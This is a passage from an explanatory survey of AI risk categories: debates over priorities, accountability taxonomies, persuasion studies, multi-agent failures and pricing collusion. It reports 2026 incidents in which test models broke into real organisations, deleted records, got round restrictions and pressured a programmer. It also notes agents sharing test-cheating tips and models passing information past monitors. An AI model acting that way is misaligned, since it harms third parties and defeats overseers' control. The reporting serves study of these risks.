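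*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both accounts into one category, "gradual loss of control". That is a mistake for anyone watching for warning signs. An official looking for blackouts and market crashes could miss disempowerment, because it could happen while GDP rises and crime falls.

| Account | What goes wrong | Role of a sudden event | What the argument most depends on |
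|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | An extremely capable AI system acts against human interests | It is the catastrophe | AI can become that capable, and people fail to control it |
| Accumulative risk | Many harms wear society down | It triggers the collapse | Damage outpaces repair, and nobody can rebuild |
| AI as a risk factor | AI makes other catastrophes more likely | It usually comes from another source, such as nuclear war | The effect is large enough to matter |
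| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | None needed | AI outcompetes people almost everywhere, and people fail to stop the process |

Decisive risk is the least connected to present harms. Fixing a biased hiring program, for example, would do little to stop a misaligned superintelligence. But a race between companies could cause both problems, because companies in a hurry may release a faulty product now and a dangerous one later.

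### Why the dispute over priorities continues

Some people put extreme risks first because, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain, preventing a catastrophe can be extremely valuable even if the catastrophe is unlikely. For example, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save, on average, 800,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the number saved is a trillion. Extinction risks also have to be addressed in advance, because people could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

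People can put extreme risks first without ignoring the rest. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, opposes making superintelligence the starting point for policy. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), takes long-term risks seriously but makes three objections. First, people who treat superintelligence as inevitable present a political choice as a fact, so the public discusses how to control it and never whether to build it. Second, the probabilities assigned to these risks are only experts' opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Third, the risk calculations look neutral but favour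 what is easy to count, so they include future lives and mostly leave out dignity and human rights.

Loi and colleagues object that present harms can never outweigh an almost infinite number of future people. This is a strong objection to the trillion, but it doesn't apply to the 800,000, which counts only people alive today. Their doubts about probabilities apply to both figures. If a policy actually lowered the risk by one in 10 million, the 800,000 would fall to 800, and nobody can reliably tell such tiny probabilities apart. That is a good reason to distrust precise rankings of AI risks, but not to assume that the chance of extinction is negligible.

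The two sides disagree less about causes than their tone suggests. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to failures of cooperation, and then to a world that can't deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment. They suspect there is a bias against such complicated paths, but admit that this needs research. They also object to where money and influence go. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of distant extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten this year's profits.

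Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating two questions that these arguments mix together: how likely and how bad a risk is, and what happens politically when people talk about it. A company could warn about extinction to delay regulation, and the danger could still be real. Researchers have tested in experiments whether such warnings distract the public from present harms.

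Sætra and Danaher suggest assessing AI risks with a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against impact that many companies already use. They tentatively place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood but lower impact. Effort should be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company, for example, can prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its whole business model has to change.

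This works only if people are willing to work together. The linguist Emily Bender has called those who warn about existential risk "not natural allies", and Sætra and Danaher admit that critics like her are unlikely to agree on a matrix. Some critics regard putting numbers on risks as political in itself. A matrix also gives each risk its own position, so it can easily miss harms that make each other worse, which are the harms Kasirzadeh worries about.

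Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, divide people differently, charting how seriously they take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many AI executives take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the bottlenecks clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are.

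Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. For example, if AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They now say that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of change.

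They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If automated research led to AI that could get around the bottlenecks, society would have much less time to adapt than they expect. So their view, like the one they criticise, depends partly on a forecast.

### Measures that serve both sides, and where they conflict

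Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as areas where the camps might cooperate. Auditors can find discrimination in a welfare program, and outside inspectors with similar powers could check a powerful model for dangerous behaviour. Each camp also has its own reasons to want limits on autonomous weapons.

Monitoring is also useful to both sides. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find. Vredenburgh suggests stress tests like those central banks use to see whether banks would survive a sudden shock. A city could test whether its hospitals would still function if their AI systems failed during a power cut. Waiting for an accident to persuade politicians is risky, because a weakening system may show no serious failures until it is close to collapse.

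Vredenburgh also explains why caution about individual products isn't enough. Each new AI system may add very little risk and bring clear benefits, so a regulator who considers them one at a time could reasonably approve them all, even if together they are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It also has support inside the industry, where the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls for a "resilience ecosystem". Backup power and staff who can work without AI would help in an ordinary outage and in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but would do little against a superintelligence that had already escaped control. Broad support for resilience also doesn't settle whether AI companies or taxpayers should pay for it.

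Conflicts remain even where both sides accept that the risks are connected. Money spent on controlling future superintelligence can't also pay for investigations of today's welfare programs. People who fear a decisive catastrophe have reason to limit access to the most powerful models, while Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to remain widely available and want society to prepare for that. Slowing AI down might give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay medical benefits.

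The hardest conflict is over central control. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring and strict development rules, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. These would give governments more power over AI, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need their citizens, and AlgorithmWatch wants people affected by AI to have more say. Courts, elected representatives and outside investigators would therefore need to be able to stop any agency strong enough to shut down a dangerous project.

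## Risks between people and AI systems

Sorting AI risks by who acts on whom requires distinguishing misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to help cause harm, from human-AI risk, in which harm can occur without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a clear case of misuse, in which hackers chose to spy and used AI to do a lot of the work. The hackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into trying to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded with a few.

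A simple test for a human-AI risk is whether it would remain if everyone who built, ran or used the system meant well. The espionage would disappear, but the man with chest pain who stays at home because of a chatbot's answer would still be in danger, so his case is a human-AI risk. The hiring program that marks down women is one too, if the employer meant no harm, because the employer dealt with the program even though the women did not.

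It works less well for a company that knows its product hurts people and keeps selling it, because the company doesn't want the harm but doesn't exactly mean well either.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) puts that company in a separate category. It sorts harms by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. It covers only harm to a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it becomes widespread enough.

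Their method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a machine can fail. At each question, a "no" settles the type and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility: many creators contribute and nobody in particular is accountable |
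| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected": for example, a research prototype leaks from a laboratory |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected": a popular product does harm by mistake |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference: a company accepts the harm as a side effect of making money |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

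Five yeses lead to type 6, state weaponization.

One of their invented stories shows how the tree works. Developers release a free chatbot that helps people talk about stress, after a six-month trial in which almost nobody regretted using it. It becomes far more popular than they expected, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 end up using it regularly. The chatbot often advises users to get some distance from the source of their stress. Because whole groups of friends hear the same advice, many of them leave their jobs or courses together, and unemployment rises. This is a type 2 risk because one team is accountable but didn't expect a major impact.

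If the developers had aimed for a billion users from the start, the same harm would be type 3. If they had also foreseen the damage and ignored it, it would be type 4. The chatbot and its advice are identical in all three versions. The tree is therefore useful to a court that wants to know what a company expected, but it doesn't explain how the harm happened. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* also leaves out whether people are involved in causing a catastrophe, and how many. Human-AI risk has no branch of its own and can fall under types 2, 3 and 4.

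Misuse doesn't match types 5 and 6 exactly either, because the questions are about the people who create the technology. Suppose many fraudsters use an ordinary company's voice-cloning service. The company didn't intend any harm, so a literal reader would choose type 3 or 4, which leaves out the fraudsters' intent. Under type 5, Critch and Russell do mention people who modify a system to cause harm, such as by adapting delivery-drone software to carry explosives, but a fraudster who only uploads a recording hasn't modified anything.

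Critch and Russell admit that a scheme for classifying harms can cover every case and still be useless. For example, someone could sort every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own questions are useful for deciding whom to hold accountable, but preventing human-AI harms also requires knowing the mechanisms behind them, which include dependence, persuasion and systems that act against what people intended.

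### Over-reliance and emotional dependence

People over-rely on an AI system when they trust it more than its accuracy justifies, or lose the ability to manage without it. They become emotionally dependent when they need it so much for comfort or company that giving it up is hard. Both can happen even if the system does what its developers trained it to do, because developers often measure how much people use a product rather than whether it does them good.

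Critch and Russell illustrate this with an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains each one to the user. The program learns from which drafts people send. People send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence, so the program gradually gives more such warnings. Users feel that it is helping them through difficult social situations, but they become more anxious and more distrustful of one another. Nobody at the company designed this or noticed it for years, though the company could have caught it by asking users how they felt about their email.

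Critch and Russell use "racketeering" for the general pattern in which a system creates problems that make people need it more. This can happen to institutions too. In another of their stories, governments use AI to mediate their negotiations. The AI settles small disputes so well that officials keep using it, but the agreements become so complicated that the governments can't handle foreign affairs without it.

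One proposed remedy is to design the AI as a player in an "assistance game". The system's goal is to serve the person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what these are and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would then be a poor strategy, because it would distort the information the system learns from. The simplest version has a serious gap, because the technology can change the person's preferences. For example, if a lonely man comes to prefer his chatbot to his friends, a system that serves his preferences will keep him talking to it.

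These stories are fiction, so they can show how dependence could arise but not how common it is. In 2026 several US states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to real users. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces private suits and has announced protections for teenagers.

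The states still have to prove these claims, and the claims describe different kinds of risk. Encouraging a user's delusions would be a human-AI harm. Helping a user plan violence against others would be misuse, because the user wants the harm, even if the company should have prevented it. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, a widespread harm of either kind could be type 3 or type 4, depending on what OpenAI expected.

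A court can decide whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, but even a proven case wouldn't show how often such harm happens. So many people use chatbots that some will go through a crisis in any given week even if chatbots play no part. To find out how much chatbots change the overall risk, researchers would have to compare similar people who use them more and less.

### Persuasion in an experiment and in daily use

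Persuasion isn't always harmful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. An experiment that measures only how far opinions move can't show which of the two occurred.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes in the first experiment. To find the effect of the arguments, the researchers compared these people with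 others who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

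The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. They were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

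The AI seems to have won through sheer quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that the other side had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. So the AI may have been giving people reasons that they couldn't inspect in practice, even though they could in theory.

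In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, while AI increased it by 21p.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4 for people. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

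In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

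Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues also found that an open conversation works, so AI could change these people's minds even though the hidden persuasion failed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the two teams' different results by separating two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to a conversation, so nearly everyone received the argument. In the hidden condition, someone who asked the chatbot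 only for recipes and help with spreadsheets might hardly have received it. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose also probably can't make 37 claims in a conversation.

Election campaigns also struggle to start conversations with voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a consulting firm reports that it sent more than 3 million texts and that about 1.2% of them led to conversations with voters, or about 35,000 conversations. If every conversation moved a voter by 13 points on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale, the average effect would be only about 0.15 points per text sent, and it would then fade.

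Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also sees no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world. These findings are reassuring about politics but less so about shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books for promotion. Chatbot persuasion nearly tripled how often people chose a promoted book. The participants had come to choose a book, so the subject was bound to come up, and many of them probably had no firm preference to overcome.

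Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them offers some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such warnings made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A plain label had little effect. According to CBS News, most US states don't even require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI.

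In all the political persuasion experiments covered here, researchers told the AI what to argue for. The experiments show what AI can do for a person who wants to persuade, such as a candidate or a fraudster. If that person uses it to do harm, that is misuse. It would be a human-AI risk if a chatbot started to steer its users without being asked, or if a misaligned system persuaded its human auditors to approve it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their experiments can't show whether a system would try this.

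### When systems act against what people intended

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into real organisations' computers, although nobody had wanted them to. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents with its Claude models. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside company, connected to the internet.

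- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
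- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, when Anthropic had found only three of these incidents, it called them closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated, and Anthropic assumed the model believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and named two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

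The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

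Opus 4.7 correctly reasoned that the company was real, but it assumed the attack was allowed and almost never checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other AI agents. (Harm among several systems does occur. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents used a hijacked wiki to share tips on cheating in tests.) The incidents Anthropic examined are therefore very different from a machine plotting against its makers, but a model that will damage real systems to finish an exercise is still dangerous.

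People also made mistakes, including connecting the tests to the internet and not specifying in the instructions which systems the models were allowed to attack. TechSpot reports that Anthropic admitted a "failure of operational security" as well as imperfect alignment. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the companies hadn't fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access. Anthropic thinks properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents.

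Anthropic is assessing its own products, although its September assessment was harsher than its first. METR, an independent evaluation group, is conducting its own investigation. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test to compare its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models wrote, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

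An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website after OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, when the agent couldn't get some of the information it requested, it circumvented the restrictions instead of stopping. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

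ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents breached Medicare systems* reports that the agent saw internal file names and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach in August while searching for misaligned behaviour, and said its models "took actions we did not intend".

The human failures in this case mostly came before and after the agent's decision to break in, and none of them was an instruction to do so. The portal had a security flaw, and OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards. After finding the breach, OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government. It then emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent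 the email. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. These failures made the breach possible or left it undiscovered for longer.

### One incident with three causes

The Opus 4.7 incident is a good test of the human-AI category because it had three causes. A misconfiguration made the internet accessible. The people running the test told the model to attack a target without saying which systems were off limits. The model then identified a real company and attacked it without checking whether it was allowed to.

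Each of these made a difference, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause. The model couldn't have reached the company if the connection had been closed. Judging by the reruns, it would probably have been less likely to attack if its instructions had been clearer. A more careful model would have stopped to check.

The incident still fits in one category, human-AI risk, because the harm came from the way an institution set up, instructed and relied on an AI system. It wasn't misuse, because nobody wanted an attack on a real company. An incident can be a human-AI risk even if the AI wasn't the main cause.

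The answer from Critch and Russell's tree is less stable, because it depends on what "the technology" means. The incident was too small to count as a harm to society, but their questions can still be applied to it. If "the technology" means Claude, Anthropic certainly expected a major impact and has warned of serious risks, so the answer would be type 4, willful indifference. That seems unfair to a company that was testing its model for dangerous abilities. If "the technology" means the test, nobody expected any effect on the outside world, and the incident looks like a type 2 laboratory leak.

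Comparing the incident with the Medicare breach and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps show how much the model's choice mattered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in the institute's test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Anthropic model in the institute's testing created online profiles and used them to try to pressure a programmer into approving harmful code. The programmer didn't approve it.

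| | Opus 4.7 incident | UK test | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A mistake | Deliberate | Deliberate, for online research |
| Task | Attack a fictional target | A cybersecurity test | Research medical spending |
| Usual safeguards | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The model's choice | Attacked a real company without checking | Put pressure on a real person | Got round a restriction |

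Better network settings would have prevented only the first case. Clearer limits on what to attack might have helped in the two security tests, but OpenAI had given its agent no reason to attack anything. In all three cases, a model went further than anyone had authorised, and developers or testers had removed the usual safeguards. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and they come from tests, where companies remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the Medicare task was ordinary enough that this depends heavily on the safeguards working.

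Classifying an incident as a human-AI risk doesn't establish who should be held responsible for it. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone committed a crime in the Medicare breach, and whether laws against computer intrusion still work when nobody ordered the intrusion.

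## Risks among AI systems

When several AI systems interact, the result can be harmful even if each one does what its owner wants. In the break-ins of 2026, by contrast, investigators could point to a particular model that had gone too far. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains how interactions between systems can cause harm. Most other surveys of AI risk concentrate on single systems, but this one leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with only one system.

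Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI systems by whether people want the systems to cooperate and whether the systems have the same goal. When systems fail to cooperate although people want them to, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete.

### Miscoordination

One company's AI agents can have exactly the same goal, unlike human teammates, who usually have some personal goals too. But the agents may still fail if there are several good ways to reach that goal and they choose different ones. Drivers, for example, all want to avoid a crash, but they can still crash if some drive on the left and others on the right.

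Suppose *n* agents each independently pick one of *k* equally good conventions at random. Whichever convention the first agent picks, each of the other *n* − 1 agents has a 1/*k* chance of matching it, so the chance that all of them match is (1/*k*)ⁿ⁻¹. With two conventions, two agents match 50% of the time, five agents 6.25% of the time, and ten agents about 0.2% of the time.

The formula assumes that no convention stands out. If each of the five agents had a 90% chance of choosing the left, they would all match about 59% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share enough preferences to coordinate.

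Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a guessing game for two language models. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the players haven't agreed what the light means. She can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them 5 points overall. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

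If the players have a probability *p* of reading the light the same way, signalling earns them 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%. With two equally good codes, *p* is 50% and the average is zero, so Alice should pay to remove the wall.

The strongest models often failed to coordinate. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "light on" for the cat anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant the dog. Some agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of Hayler and colleagues' nine coordination tasks.

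Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become rarer as AI improved, but so far the evidence is mixed. Two small models found the safe strategy in the guessing game, while much larger ones missed it. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

When Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a shared rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, failures fell in six of the nine tasks for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. However, the rule also made agents too cautious in tasks where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

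AI agents that can talk to each other may still not help each other, even though talking should make coordination easy by letting one agent announce a plan for the others to follow. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model into a 20-round game and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent had tasks that required information held by others. Asking for information and sending it carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

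With perfect play, the group would complete about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The o3 agents failed to pass on information, even though they lost nothing by sharing it.

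These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the result shows a problem with sorting failures by the agents' goals. The o3 agents were given the same goal but behaved rather like rivals. Someone who read their instructions would call this miscoordination, while someone who watched them play might call it conflict. Yadav and colleagues also found that the right remedy depended on the cause. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions helped models that struggled with the task itself.

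### Conflict

Suppose two neighbouring countries each let an AI agent manage their side of a dispute over fishing waters. Each agent can hold back or escalate, for instance by sending patrol boats. The table lists country A's gain or loss first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| A escalates | +2, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A does better by escalating, because it gains 2 instead of nothing. If B escalates, A still does better by escalating, because it loses 3 instead of 4. The same is true for B. Both therefore escalate and lose 3 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

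Each agent is doing what is best for its own country given what the other might do, so neither is misaligned. Making every AI system loyal to its owner therefore wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, and could make it worse if a more obedient agent is less likely to hold back.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for another, which includes overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. In a 2024 experiment they describe, AI agents shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced models avoided depleting them only 54% of the time.

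In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally an accident replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

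Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A defence ministry that tested a model only in crises without a deadline could therefore badly misjudge how it would act under time pressure.

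Payne's simulation covered only 21 games, and a model that recognises a scenario as a game may take risks that it would advise a real government against. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar behaviour in simulations with 12 other models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders. These results are good evidence against letting such models make military decisions alone, but they don't show how likely an AI-caused war is.

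### Collusion

Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices. If both agents keep prices high, each shop earns 10 a month. If one agent undercuts the other, its shop earns 18 that month, but the other agent then cuts its price too, and each shop earns 4 a month from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping prices high forever is worth 10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − *w*). Undercutting is worth 18 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*). High prices are at least as good when:

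10 ≥ 18(1 − *w*) + 4*w*, so *w* ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) ≈ 0.57

An agent with a weight of 0.5 would undercut, because undercutting is worth 22 and keeping prices high only 20. With a weight of 0.8, keeping prices high is worth 50 and undercutting only 34. Two patient agents can therefore overcharge customers indefinitely without exchanging messages, as long as each expects the other to retaliate against undercutting.

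In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. They varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
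| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results are what economists would expect. Differences in patience or data and a larger number of sellers make it harder to sustain high prices, although three agents charged more than two did. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Regulators therefore can't assume that every difference between agents will protect customers.

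The way a company sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheapest seller wins all the customers, which normally pushes prices down close to cost. Language models that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that received only periodic summaries, and answered with a range of prices to try, pushed prices down. When the researchers mixed set-ups, one agent sometimes set a high price while the other regularly priced just below it. Both could still earn more than in a competitive market.

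Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning. Customers pay the same inflated price whether or not the pricing meets that definition, but a competition authority may need evidence of an agreement between people, which might not exist here.

Real markets also provide some evidence. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing software from 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. Hammond and colleagues put the increase at 28%. The software predated today's language model agents, so the finding shows that the problem can occur outside a simulation but not how large it would be with those agents.

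Collusion could also undermine AI safety. Developers often use one AI system to check another, which works only if the checker doesn't collude with the system it is checking. Experiments have shown that language models can sometimes pass each other information that a monitoring system doesn't notice. Researchers know little about how well existing safety methods would work against such collusion.

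### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that make these failures more likely. The factors overlap, and the list may not be complete.

- Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another doesn't. A seller's agent may know that a used car is in good condition, but if the buyer's agent has no reason to believe it, the car stays unsold.
- Network effects are changes in a whole group that come from the way its members are connected. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of only about 6% per rewrite is enough to do that.
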